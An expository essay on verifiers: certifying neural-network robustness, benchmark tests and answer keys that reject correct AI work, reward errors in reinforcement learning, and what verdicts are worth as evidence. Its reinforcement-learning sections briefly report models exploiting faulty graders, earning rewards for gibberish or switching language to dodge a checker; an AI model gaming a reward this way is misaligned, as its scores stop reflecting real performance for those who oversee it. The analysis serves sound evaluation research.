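The simplest way to look for a certificate is *interval bound propagation*. The verifier starts with a range for each input and uses interval arithmetic to compute ranges for the first layer, then does the same for each later layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, the verifier issues a certificate.

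The error from x − x can recur at every layer. For example, a network could have two inputs, x and y, that both lie between −1 and 1. Each layer computes the sum and the difference of the two numbers it receives.

| Layer | What it computes | True range of each | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + y and x − y | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 2 | 2x and 2y | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| 3 | 2x + 2y and 2x − 2y | −4 to 4 | −8 to 8 |
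| 4 | 4x and 4y | −4 to 4 | −16 to 16 |

The first layer's bounds are exact because x and y are independent. Both inputs to each later layer depend on the same x and y, but the intervals don't record this. By layer 4 the bounds are four times too wide. The network meets a requirement that no output exceed 5, but the verifier can't prove it.

In this example, the verifier could avoid the error by writing each number as a formula in x and y. It would then compute the first output of layer 4 as 4x, which is at most 4. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, most commonly *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A verifier that works with linear formulas has to enclose ReLU's bent graph between straight lines. For a number z between −1 and 1, it can use 0 as the lower line and (z + 1)/2 as the upper one. At z = 0, ReLU gives exactly 0, but these lines allow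 any value from 0 to 0.5.

Splitting helps here too, because ReLU is one straight line when z is negative and another when z is positive. The verifier can treat the two cases separately and lose no precision at that step. But with 50 such steps, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools at this year's competition combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

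A verifier can also bound several ReLUs together, which is the network equivalent of a relational domain. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that this gives tighter bounds but takes much longer, and proposes doing it only for a few selected neurons.

Even bounding a whole layer at once isn't always enough. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for some networks the error of any such method can be arbitrarily large. These methods enclose a layer's possible outputs in a *convex* region, which contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If the true outputs lie along a bend, the region also includes points inside the bend that the network never produces, and a later layer may give its most extreme result at those points.

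### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

A network's *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that a verifier certifies. Its *accuracy under attack* is the share that it still labels correctly after researchers search for small changes to the images that would make it fail.

What we'd like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no permitted change works. A valid certificate rules out every attack, so this share can't be lower than the certified accuracy. A successful attack rules out robustness, so it can't be higher than the accuracy under attack:

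certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for pairs of networks with the same architecture. For the attacks, they used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong methods. They trained the "teacher" in each pair to resist attacks, and the "student" both to resist attacks and to be easy to certify. The figures below are for CIFAR-10.

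| Network | Permitted change | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is between 35.84% and 36.69%. For the teacher, we know little more than that it is at most 41.99%. AutoAttack missed very few weaknesses in the student and may have missed few in the teacher, but the student's training made it unusually easy to analyse, so its result may not carry over.

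The teachers' "about 0%" is a rough figure. For each teacher, Melis and colleagues tried to certify the first ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none. Even if those ten images were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a certified accuracy of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

The networks that do best under attack score much higher than any of these. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one that keeps 70.69% accuracy at 8/255. The highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, from a network with a special architecture. These are different networks, so the two figures aren't a lower and an upper bound on the robust accuracy of either one, but they show how far provable robustness lags behind robustness that nobody has yet broken.

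When a verifier splits cases until it reaches an answer, we can also bound the true value without a separate attack. Ladner and colleagues include results for a narrower and a wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. The competition's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. For the narrower network, it certified 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the true value is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true value is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

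The narrower network's certified accuracy is nearly six points higher, but the two ranges overlap. The wider network may be the more robust one and have scored lower only because it is harder to analyse.

### Training networks to be certifiable

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To make a network robust, we would ideally use the loss on the worst permitted version of each image, but this is too hard to compute. Adversarial training uses the worst version that an attack can find, which may underestimate the loss. *Certified training* uses the bounds from a verifier, which may overestimate it. Recent methods mix the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

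α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A larger α generally makes the network easier to certify and less accurate. Interval bounds are the loosest kind, yet Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter ones consistently gives worse results. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump about as the network changes, so it is harder to minimise.

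The students in the table come from a method of this kind, in which the network also learns from its teacher's outputs. On unaltered images, the student is about 9 points less accurate than its teacher at 2/255 and about 20 points less accurate at 8/255. Larger networks that resist attacks but have no certificates are more accurate still, at 82 to 94% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (*VanillaBench*, 2026).

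The students also do slightly worse than their teachers under attack, so there is no sign that certified training made these networks more robust than adversarial training did. It did make their robustness provable, which is very useful to someone who expects attackers to find better methods than AutoAttack, but not to someone who expects no attackers.

In the earlier example, adding a final line to the dosing program made it provable without changing any dose. Nobody knows a similar way to make a network's robustness provable without affecting its accuracy.

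*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) examined progress on this trade-off. For each of four methods, the researchers tried 300 combinations of settings per task and kept those that no other combination beat on both accuracy and certified accuracy. At 2/255, the newer methods were better than published results had suggested. At 8/255, training on interval bounds, a method from 2019, was still among the best when accuracy on unaltered images mattered more.

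Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, the results were always worse. Each certificate is still valid for its own image, but a network can probably be certified on a slightly smaller share of new images than the published figure.

Certificates also take a long time to compute. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which combinations were best.

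### "Not proved safe" and "found unsafe"

A certified accuracy of 60.28%, like that of the wider network, is easy to misread. It seems to mean that an attacker could fool the network on the other 39.72% of images. In fact, those images fall into three groups:

- The network mislabels 14.63% of all images even when nobody has altered them.
- For 10.76%, it gets the original right, but the verifier found a change that makes it fail.
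- For 14.33%, the verifier ran out of time. Nobody knows whether a harmful change exists.

Calling the last group "vulnerable" treats a lack of proof as evidence of a flaw. A manager who reads 467 alarms from Astrée as 467 bugs makes the same mistake. The competition's scoring avoids this by treating "unknown" as a separate verdict. Ladner and colleagues describe a scheme in which a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

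Some of the 1,433 images in the last group may well be safe, and leaving any safe image uncertified is a false rejection. But the verifier has not proved any of them safe. Certifying the whole group would avoid those false rejections, but it would make the verifier unsound if even one of the images had a harmful change.

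## How tests and graders reject correct work by mistake

A sound analyser rejects some safe programs because it over-approximates, but the same over-approximation ensures that every program it accepts is safe. Many other false rejections come with no such guarantee. The tester who typed "100 or more" instead of "more than 100" rejects the safe dosing program and still can't guarantee that the programs they accept are safe.

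Mistakes like this are common in the tests and answer keys that people use to grade AI systems. These verifiers judge a single piece of work, such as a change to a program or the answer to a physics problem, and the work is correct if it meets the task's requirements. A grader may reject correct work because it requires something the task didn't include, because its reference answer is wrong, or because it fails to recognize a right answer in an unfamiliar form.

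### Tests that demand too much

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies have used to compare their models. Each task starts from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a *patch*, a set of code changes, that solves the problem. The patch must then pass tests that the model never sees. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests sometimes depend on details of that fix.

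OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks and discard those with faulty tests or vague descriptions. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the remaining 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training, and many of the tests rejected correct patches.

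The second reason rests on an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- 35.5% had *narrow* tests, which insist on details of the code that the task leaves open. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
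- 18.8% had *wide* tests, which check for things the description doesn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. The true share may be higher because the audit covered only 138 tasks. But it is probably well below the 59.4% found among those tasks, because o3 consistently solved the other 362, which would be very unlikely if their tests rejected most correct patches.

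Narrow tests can also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter with this name. A model that hadn't memorised this could write an equally good patch and fail the tests.

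OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice too later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then examined these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming faults in 200. Engineers, working in parallel with five to a task, confirmed faults in 249. Not all of these faults cause false rejections. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, which lets unfinished work pass.

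### Errors in the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and rewrote them to have numerical answers, so that no grader would have to decide whether two formulas are equal. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have made several mistakes. When the researchers reviewed these with the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

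A typical problem in this set would take a world expert up to a day or so, so the person writing the answer key could easily make a mistake. When a model is about as reliable as that person, a mismatch gives little reason to think the model is wrong rather than the key.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. On four of them, they examined 250 questions for which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

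| Benchmark | Flawed question or reference answer | Grader's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases. Of the other 238, at least the 95 grader errors were false rejections, because the question was clear and the model's answer was right. In one of these, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6·P/18 and the model gave P/(3√6), which is the same quantity. PHYBench's grader, which measures how much one expression must change to become the other, gave it no credit.

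A flawed question may not have a right answer. One question from one of the other two benchmarks asks for the energy of a magnetic system but doesn't say which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A grader can't be right or wrong about the answer until someone specifies the convention.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of that rise may come from removing questions, since only 116 of the original 202 remain in the corrected benchmark.

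### Auditing acceptances as well as rejections

An audit that examines only rejected work can raise a score but not lower it. If Astra and a physicist had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them.

Other audits recheck only accepted work, so they can lower a score but not raise it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184, or 19.78%, failed. One task required a program to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Under the stricter tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped from first place to fifth.

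METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers decide which changes a project adopts. METR concluded that projects would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. But some of the maintainers' rejections were about style, which the tests aren't meant to check, so a rejected patch may still fix the problem.

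The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that the tests had rejected. They found valid patches for only one task. OpenAI's much higher figure of 59.4% measures something different. OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed and counted those whose tests or descriptions had serious faults, while METR counted tasks where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR's sample of 27 tasks is also small, so the true share could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence.

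Maintainers make inconsistent decisions too. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides its results by 0.68, so a model whose patches are approved 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. This assumes that the maintainers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones.

Another approach is to have maintainers write the grading criteria in advance. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that more than 20 maintainers built this way. Each task took 40 hours of work.

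Adding graders helps most when they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading AI judges was worth only about two independent votes.

### Graders that give rewards

A grader's errors also affect any model that developers train on its verdicts. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes several answers to each problem, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

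For mathematics, the verifier is often a set of rules that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. The rules may count 1/2 and 0.5 as equal but not 3 hours and 180 minutes, because nobody can foresee every form of a right answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common rule-based verifiers. Over 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

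*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. This is a share of the rejections, while the 14% is a share of the right answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right and the verifier rejects 14% of those 70, or about 10. It also rejects the 30 wrong answers, so a quarter of its rejections are false. The most common cause of false rejections in *TinyV* was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

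The alternative is a *model-based judge*, a language model that compares the answer with the reference. It can work out that 3 hours is 180 minutes, but it may also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report these error rates on MATH-500, a standard set of problems:

| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

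This judge did worse on both counts. Others tend to be too strict. One that Gupta and Joshi mention accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### The expected reward for a right answer

Let r be the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer earns 1 with probability 1 − r and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 1 − r. A wrong answer's expected reward is a. The difference between them is

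J = 1 − r − a.

Training compares each answer with the average for the same problem. If a share p of the model's answers are right, the average reward is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a, which equals a + pJ. Subtracting this average gives:

- for a right answer, (1 − r) − (a + pJ) = (1 − p)J
- for a wrong answer, a − (a + pJ) = −pJ

Errors shrink both numbers by the factor J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. (Some training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which adds another factor.) On MATH-500, right answers get nearly the same average reward from the rules (0.896) as from the language model (0.838), but wrong answers get 0 from the rules and 0.336 from the language model. J is the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers, so it is 0.896 for the rules and 0.502 for the language model. If J is 0, right and wrong answers get the same average reward, and if it is negative,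 wrong answers get more.

Random errors therefore mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But J alone doesn't predict whether training will succeed, since a different model collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

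### Errors with a pattern

The calculation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any right answer. But a rule-based verifier always rejects certain forms of a right answer. If the reference is "180 minutes" and the model always writes "3 hours", every attempt earns 0. No attempt scores above average, so the model learns nothing from a problem it has solved. Xu and colleagues found that early in training, the rules rejected all eight attempts at about half of the problems, though only 35% of the problems had no correct attempt.

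A model may also learn to avoid the form of answer that a verifier rejects. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier rejected answers in English, and the model started answering in Chinese.

False acceptances with a pattern can be much more damaging. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers, and the training reduced its errors on a fixed set of answers. They then used it to reward another model. After about 450 steps, that model was being rewarded for answers that were just a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Its rewards rose sharply while a separate check by GPT-4o showed that its answers were getting worse, and the training run eventually collapsed. A different type of judge, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no such problem in a similar run.

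### Loosening and tightening a grader

One way to reduce false rejections is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject, and accept any it judges correct. This can't add false rejections, but it can add false acceptances.

Suppose the rules accept no wrong answers, and the second check approves a share s of the right answers that the rules rejected and a share t of the wrong ones. Then r falls by rs, a rises from 0 to t, and J improves only if

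rs > t.

For the rules on MATH-500, r is 0.104. Even a second check that accepted every right answer the rules had rejected would lower J if it also accepted more than 10.4% of the wrong ones. If the language model in the table were the second check and kept the same error rates on this task, r would fall by 0.087 but a would rise by 0.336, so J would drop from 0.896 to about 0.65.

Huang and colleagues tried this arrangement with a small untrained judge. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, the judge accepted only about half of the correct ones, and about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. But the rules had already accepted most correct answers, so over 98% of all accepted answers were still correct. A model trained with the rules and the judge together averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

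Xu and colleagues trained their own second checker, TinyV, and report a similar gain, from 51.8% to 54.5% on average for one model. Nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark they had built from questions whose answers are hard to verify. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose or fell by about a point. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

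Making a grader stricter can cause it to reject correct work. In a study of the programming benchmark MBPP that Gupta and Joshi cite, 15.3% of a model's programs passed the original tests and failed a stricter set. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the stricter tests had also rejected correct ones. In another study, language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. *SWE-ABS* also uses tests written by a language model, so some of the 2,184 patches that failed its stricter tests may be correct.

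## What an acceptance and a rejection are worth as evidence

A verifier's error rates measure how often it rejects safe systems and accepts unsafe ones. Someone who has received a verdict needs to know how likely that verdict is to be wrong, and this probability can be very different from the error rates.

Suppose a hospital group receives 1,000 dosing programs, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. Verifier A is a faithful tester, so it never rejects a safe program, but it accepts 20 of the unsafe ones. Verifier B reads the programs and is sound, but it finds a proof for only 600 of the safe ones.

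| | Safe, accepted | Unsafe, accepted | Safe, rejected | Unsafe, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 900 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| **B** | 600 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

All of A's rejections are right, but 20 of its 920 acceptances (2.2%) are wrong. All of B's acceptances are right, but 300 of its 400 rejections (75%) are wrong. A rejection by B therefore lowers a program's chance of being safe only from 90% to 75%.

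Running both verifiers sorts the programs into three groups. The 600 that B accepts are all safe, and the 80 that A rejects are all unsafe. The other 320, which A accepts and B rejects, consist of 300 safe programs and 20 unsafe ones, so each has a 93.75% chance of being safe. This holds whether or not A and B make their mistakes independently, because A accepts every safe program and B rejects every unsafe one.

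### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Let p be the share of systems that are safe, also called the base rate. As with the graders, let r be the share of safe systems that the verifier rejects and a the share of unsafe systems that it accepts. Bayes' rule then gives

P(safe, given acceptance) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

P(unsafe, given rejection) = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pr].

In each case we divide the correct verdicts of one kind by all the verdicts of that kind. For A, r is 0 and a is 0.2. For B, r is 1/3 and a is 0. If we keep these rates and change only the base rate, the results vary enormously:

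| Share of systems that are safe | A's acceptances that are right | B's rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.8% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 25% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 75% |
| 10% | 35.7% | 96.4% |

A's rejections and B's acceptances don't appear in the table because they are right at every base rate. When a is 0, the formula's term for false acceptances is also 0, and p cancels out. So a person who relies on a guarantee, unlike one who relies on A's acceptances, doesn't need to know what fraction of systems are safe.

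The rule is easier to apply with odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a system is safe by (1 − r)/a, and a rejection multiplies them by r/(1 − a). For the hospital, the odds start at 9 to 1. An acceptance by A multiplies them by 5, giving 45 to 1, and a rejection by B divides them by 3, giving 3 to 1. This multiplier is called a *likelihood ratio*, and Barnes (2006), commenting on a book by the philosopher Sherri Roush, presents it as a natural measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. A verifier that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so its acceptances don't change the odds.

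The value of a depends on which unsafe systems the verifier is given. A misses 20% of these hundred programs, perhaps because most developers make mistakes that show up on ordinary inputs. If a builder who knows A's window writes all the unsafe programs, as in the proof of Theorem 9, A accepts them all. Then a is 1, and an acceptance is no evidence of safety.

### Do unfaithful verifiers add any ground for trust?

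Gumbau Mezquita calls the class of faithful black-box verifiers the Trust Set and uses his Proposition 4 to set aside all the others. According to the proposition, an unfaithful verifier either accepts nothing, which makes it useless, or rejects a "genuinely safe" system. He concludes that either way it provides no ground for trust that Theorem 9 hasn't already addressed.

The proof starts from the definition that an unfaithful verifier fails to accept some system whose observed behaviour was entirely correct. Gumbau Mezquita then argues that if a verifier accepts no system with a correct record, it never accepts anything. That doesn't follow, because it may accept systems with faulty records. For example, a tester built backwards might accept a dosing program exactly when it observes a dose above 100. It rejects every correct record but accepts many programs, all of them unsafe. Anyone who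 knows about the mistake can still use the tester, since an acceptance proves that the program is unsafe.

This gap in the proof doesn't make the proposition false. The backwards tester rejects systems with correct records, and a safe system can have the same record as any of them, as we saw with the program M′. So the tester still falls under the other alternative.

The conclusion about trust is harder to defend. If a ground for trust means a guarantee that accepted systems are safe, neither faithful nor unfaithful black-box verifiers provide one, because neither kind checks what happens outside its window. If it means evidence, the conclusion is wrong, because an unfaithful verifier's acceptances can be stronger evidence than a faithful one's.

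Suppose the hospital turns A into a stricter check, C, which also rejects programs whose average dose in testing is above 90. C rejects 90 of the 900 safe programs because their average doses are high. It also rejects 15 of the 20 unsafe programs that A missed, because programs that come close to the limit on the tested inputs often exceed it on others. C then accepts 810 safe programs and 5 unsafe ones, so only 0.6% of its acceptances are wrong, compared with 2.2% of A's. But C's rejections are much weaker evidence than A's, since only 95 of the 185 are right.

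In general, let u be the share of safe systems accepted by the old tester that the new rule rejects, and let v be the corresponding share of unsafe systems. The new rule multiplies the likelihood ratio of an acceptance by

(1 − u)/(1 − v).

This is greater than 1 exactly when v is greater than u. For C, u is 0.1 and v is 0.75, so the ratio rises from 5 to 18. If the hospital instead tossed a coin for each program that A accepted and rejected it on tails, u and v would both be 0.5 on average, so the hospital would lose half of its safe programs and learn nothing about the rest. Strictness helps only when the extra reason for rejecting is more common among unsafe systems than safe ones, and someone has to establish that by looking at real systems.

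The Trust Set excludes C but includes the verifier that accepts everything. Membership justifies trusting a verifier's rejections, if any, but is a poor guide to how much evidence its acceptances provide.

Proposition 4 covers only black-box verifiers, and its conclusion would be false for verifiers that read programs. B rejects 300 safe programs, but every program it accepts is safe. A different sound verifier might reject fewer, but any sound verifier that always answers must reject some safe programs. Gumbau Mezquita remarks that any verifier intended to certify, rather than obstruct, is faithful. By that standard, Astrée and most type checkers would count as obstructive, even though they certify large amounts of software.

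### Tracking the truth

Philosophers have long asked what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gives two conditions:

- If the statement were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the statement were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both conditions *tracks* the truth. If a manager believes that a program is safe exactly when a verifier accepts it, the condition about falsity rules out a false acceptance, and the condition about truth rules out a false rejection. If the manager's belief is instead that a rejected program is unsafe, the condition about falsity rules out a false rejection, and the condition about truth rules out a false acceptance. A faithful verifier can therefore meet the condition about falsity for its rejections while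 failing it for its acceptances.

These conditions are weaker than soundness and completeness because they concern only situations close to the actual one. Nozick discusses the case of Henry, who sees a real barn from the road. If the region is full of papier-mâché imitations, Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because he would probably believe it even if he were looking at an imitation. He may well know if the only imitations are in another country.

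A manager who relies on a tester's acceptance may or may not meet the condition about falsity, depending on which mistakes the developer might easily have made. Suppose the developer limits doses with a single line of code, and the only mistake they might easily have made is leaving it out. Without that line, the program would output 101 for input 101, and a tester who runs inputs 0 to 999 would see the error. The manager therefore meets the condition, even though the tester isn't sound. If the developer might just as easily have mishandled input 5,000, the manager doesn't meet it, because the tester doesn't run that input.

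The condition about truth is meant to exclude cases such as a person floating in a tank who believes he is in a tank only because scientists are stimulating his brain to make him believe it. He wouldn't believe it if he weren't in the tank, but the scientists could just as easily have given him the opposite belief, so he doesn't know it. The condition can seem too demanding for verifiers. Suppose B finds a valid proof one second before its time limit and would have failed on a slightly slower computer. The program is safe, but B could easily have rejected it, so the manager apparently doesn't know that it is safe, even with a proof. Nozick's full theory has a possible answer, because it considers only situations in which the person uses the same method. If the manager's method is to check this particular proof, it doesn't matter how close B came to missing it.

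Roush replaced "would" with probabilities. *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* sets out her version, in which a person must be at least 1 − α likely not to believe the statement if it is false, and at least 1 − α likely to believe it if it is true. For a manager who follows a verifier, this means neither a nor r may exceed α. If α is 0.05, A fails because a is 0.2, and B fails because r is 1/3.

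The base rate doesn't appear in these conditions. Suppose a verifier meets them with r and a both equal to 0.05, but only 10 of the 1,000 programs are safe. On average it accepts 9.5 safe programs and 49.5 unsafe ones, so 84% of its acceptances are wrong. *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* contrasts tracking with the theory of Alvin Goldman, who asks whether the process behind a belief usually produces true beliefs. Here, believing that a program is safe because the verifier accepted it usually produces a false belief. Goldman's question is more useful than tracking to a hospital deciding whether to install an accepted program.

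Most epistemologists now reject the condition about falsity, mainly because of an objection by Keith DeRose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). George can see his hands, and if he had lost them he wouldn't believe he had them, so he meets the condition for knowing that he has hands. But if he were the handless victim of a demon who deceived him about everything, he would still believe he wasn't one. The condition therefore implies that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of deception, which sounds absurd.

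The manager is in the same position as George. If the simple mistake is the only one the developer could have made, the manager knows by Nozick's conditions that the program is safe. But by the same conditions, the manager doesn't know that nobody has rigged the program to behave well on inputs 0 to 999 and overdose patients on the rest. If someone had, the tester would still accept the program, and the manager would still believe that it wasn't rigged.

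The tester's acceptance does nothing to rule out a program rigged in this way. To be confident that nobody rigged the program, we need other evidence, such as the developer's character or a reading of the code. This objection doesn't apply to B's acceptances, because a sound verifier would reject the rigged program too.

Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition: in every nearby situation in which the person believes the statement, it is true. (He calls this "safety", a property of beliefs that is unrelated to the safety of programs.) A sound verifier meets both Sosa's condition and Nozick's condition about falsity, because "it rejects every unsafe system" and "every system it accepts is safe" both mean that it makes no false acceptances. Once a verifier can make mistakes, the corresponding rates differ. Verifier A rejects 80% of unsafe programs, while 97.8% of the programs it accepts are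 safe. If the base rate falls to 50%, it still rejects 80% of unsafe programs, but only 83.3% of the programs it accepts are safe.

### How safe is safe enough?

A 97.8% chance of being safe may be plenty for one program and far too little for another. Let q be the probability that a program is safe, given everything the hospital knows, including the verdict. Let U be the loss from deploying an unsafe program and S the loss from refusing a safe one, each compared with making the right choice. The expected loss is (1 − q)U if the hospital deploys the program and qS if it refuses. Deploying is better when

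(1 − q)U < qS, which means q > U/(U + S).

If deploying an unsafe program is k times as bad as refusing a safe one, deploying is the better choice when the probability that the program is safe is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 50% when the errors are equally bad, 90% when k is 9 and 99% when k is 99.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, studies decisions of this kind and warns against economically incoherent cost tables, which are easy to produce by counting a benefit twice. If a safe program would save the hospital $1 million, for instance, the hospital can record this as a gain from deploying the program or as a loss from rejecting it, but not both.

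The scoring rules of verification competitions also imply thresholds. SV-COMP still uses the points listed in *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024), which award 2 points for a correct TRUE and deduct 32 for a wrong one. A verifier therefore gains on average by answering TRUE only if 2q > 32(1 − q), where q is the probability that the answer is correct, so q must exceed about 94.1%. The threshold for FALSE is the same because the reward and the penalty are both half as large. The rules thus require no more confidence for an acceptance than for a rejection, even though they penalize a false acceptance twice as heavily. The neural network competition that Ladner and colleagues describe awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so its threshold is 93.75%.

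SV-COMP's real confidence threshold is somewhat higher. According to course slides from UNSW (2026), a result counts as correct only if a separate program, a validator, confirms the evidence that comes with it. If validators confirm only half of a verifier's correct TRUE answers, each correct answer is worth 1 point on average, and the confidence threshold rises to 97%.

The hospital can use the same reasoning to choose between A and B. Let refusing a safe program cost 1 unit and deploying an unsafe one k units. The total losses for the 1,000 programs are:

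| Policy | Loss |
|---|---|
| Deploy every program | 100k |
| Deploy what A accepts | 20k |
| Deploy what B accepts | 300 |
| Refuse every program | 900 |

A is the better choice when k is below 15, and B when k is above 15. If the hospital has only A and k is above 45, it should refuse every program, including those A accepts. If it has only B and k is below 3, it should deploy even the programs B rejects, since three quarters of them are safe.

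Running both verifiers doesn't reduce the loss by itself. The hospital still has to deploy or refuse the 320 programs on which they disagree. It loses 20k units if it deploys them and 300 if it refuses them, the same as if it had followed A or B alone. But it now knows which programs to inspect. When k is 15, an inspection that always found the truth would save 300 units, so it would be worth paying up to about 0.94 units per program.

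Running a verifier also takes resources, so we have to decide when it is worth running. Doctors face a similar decision when a test carries risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between.

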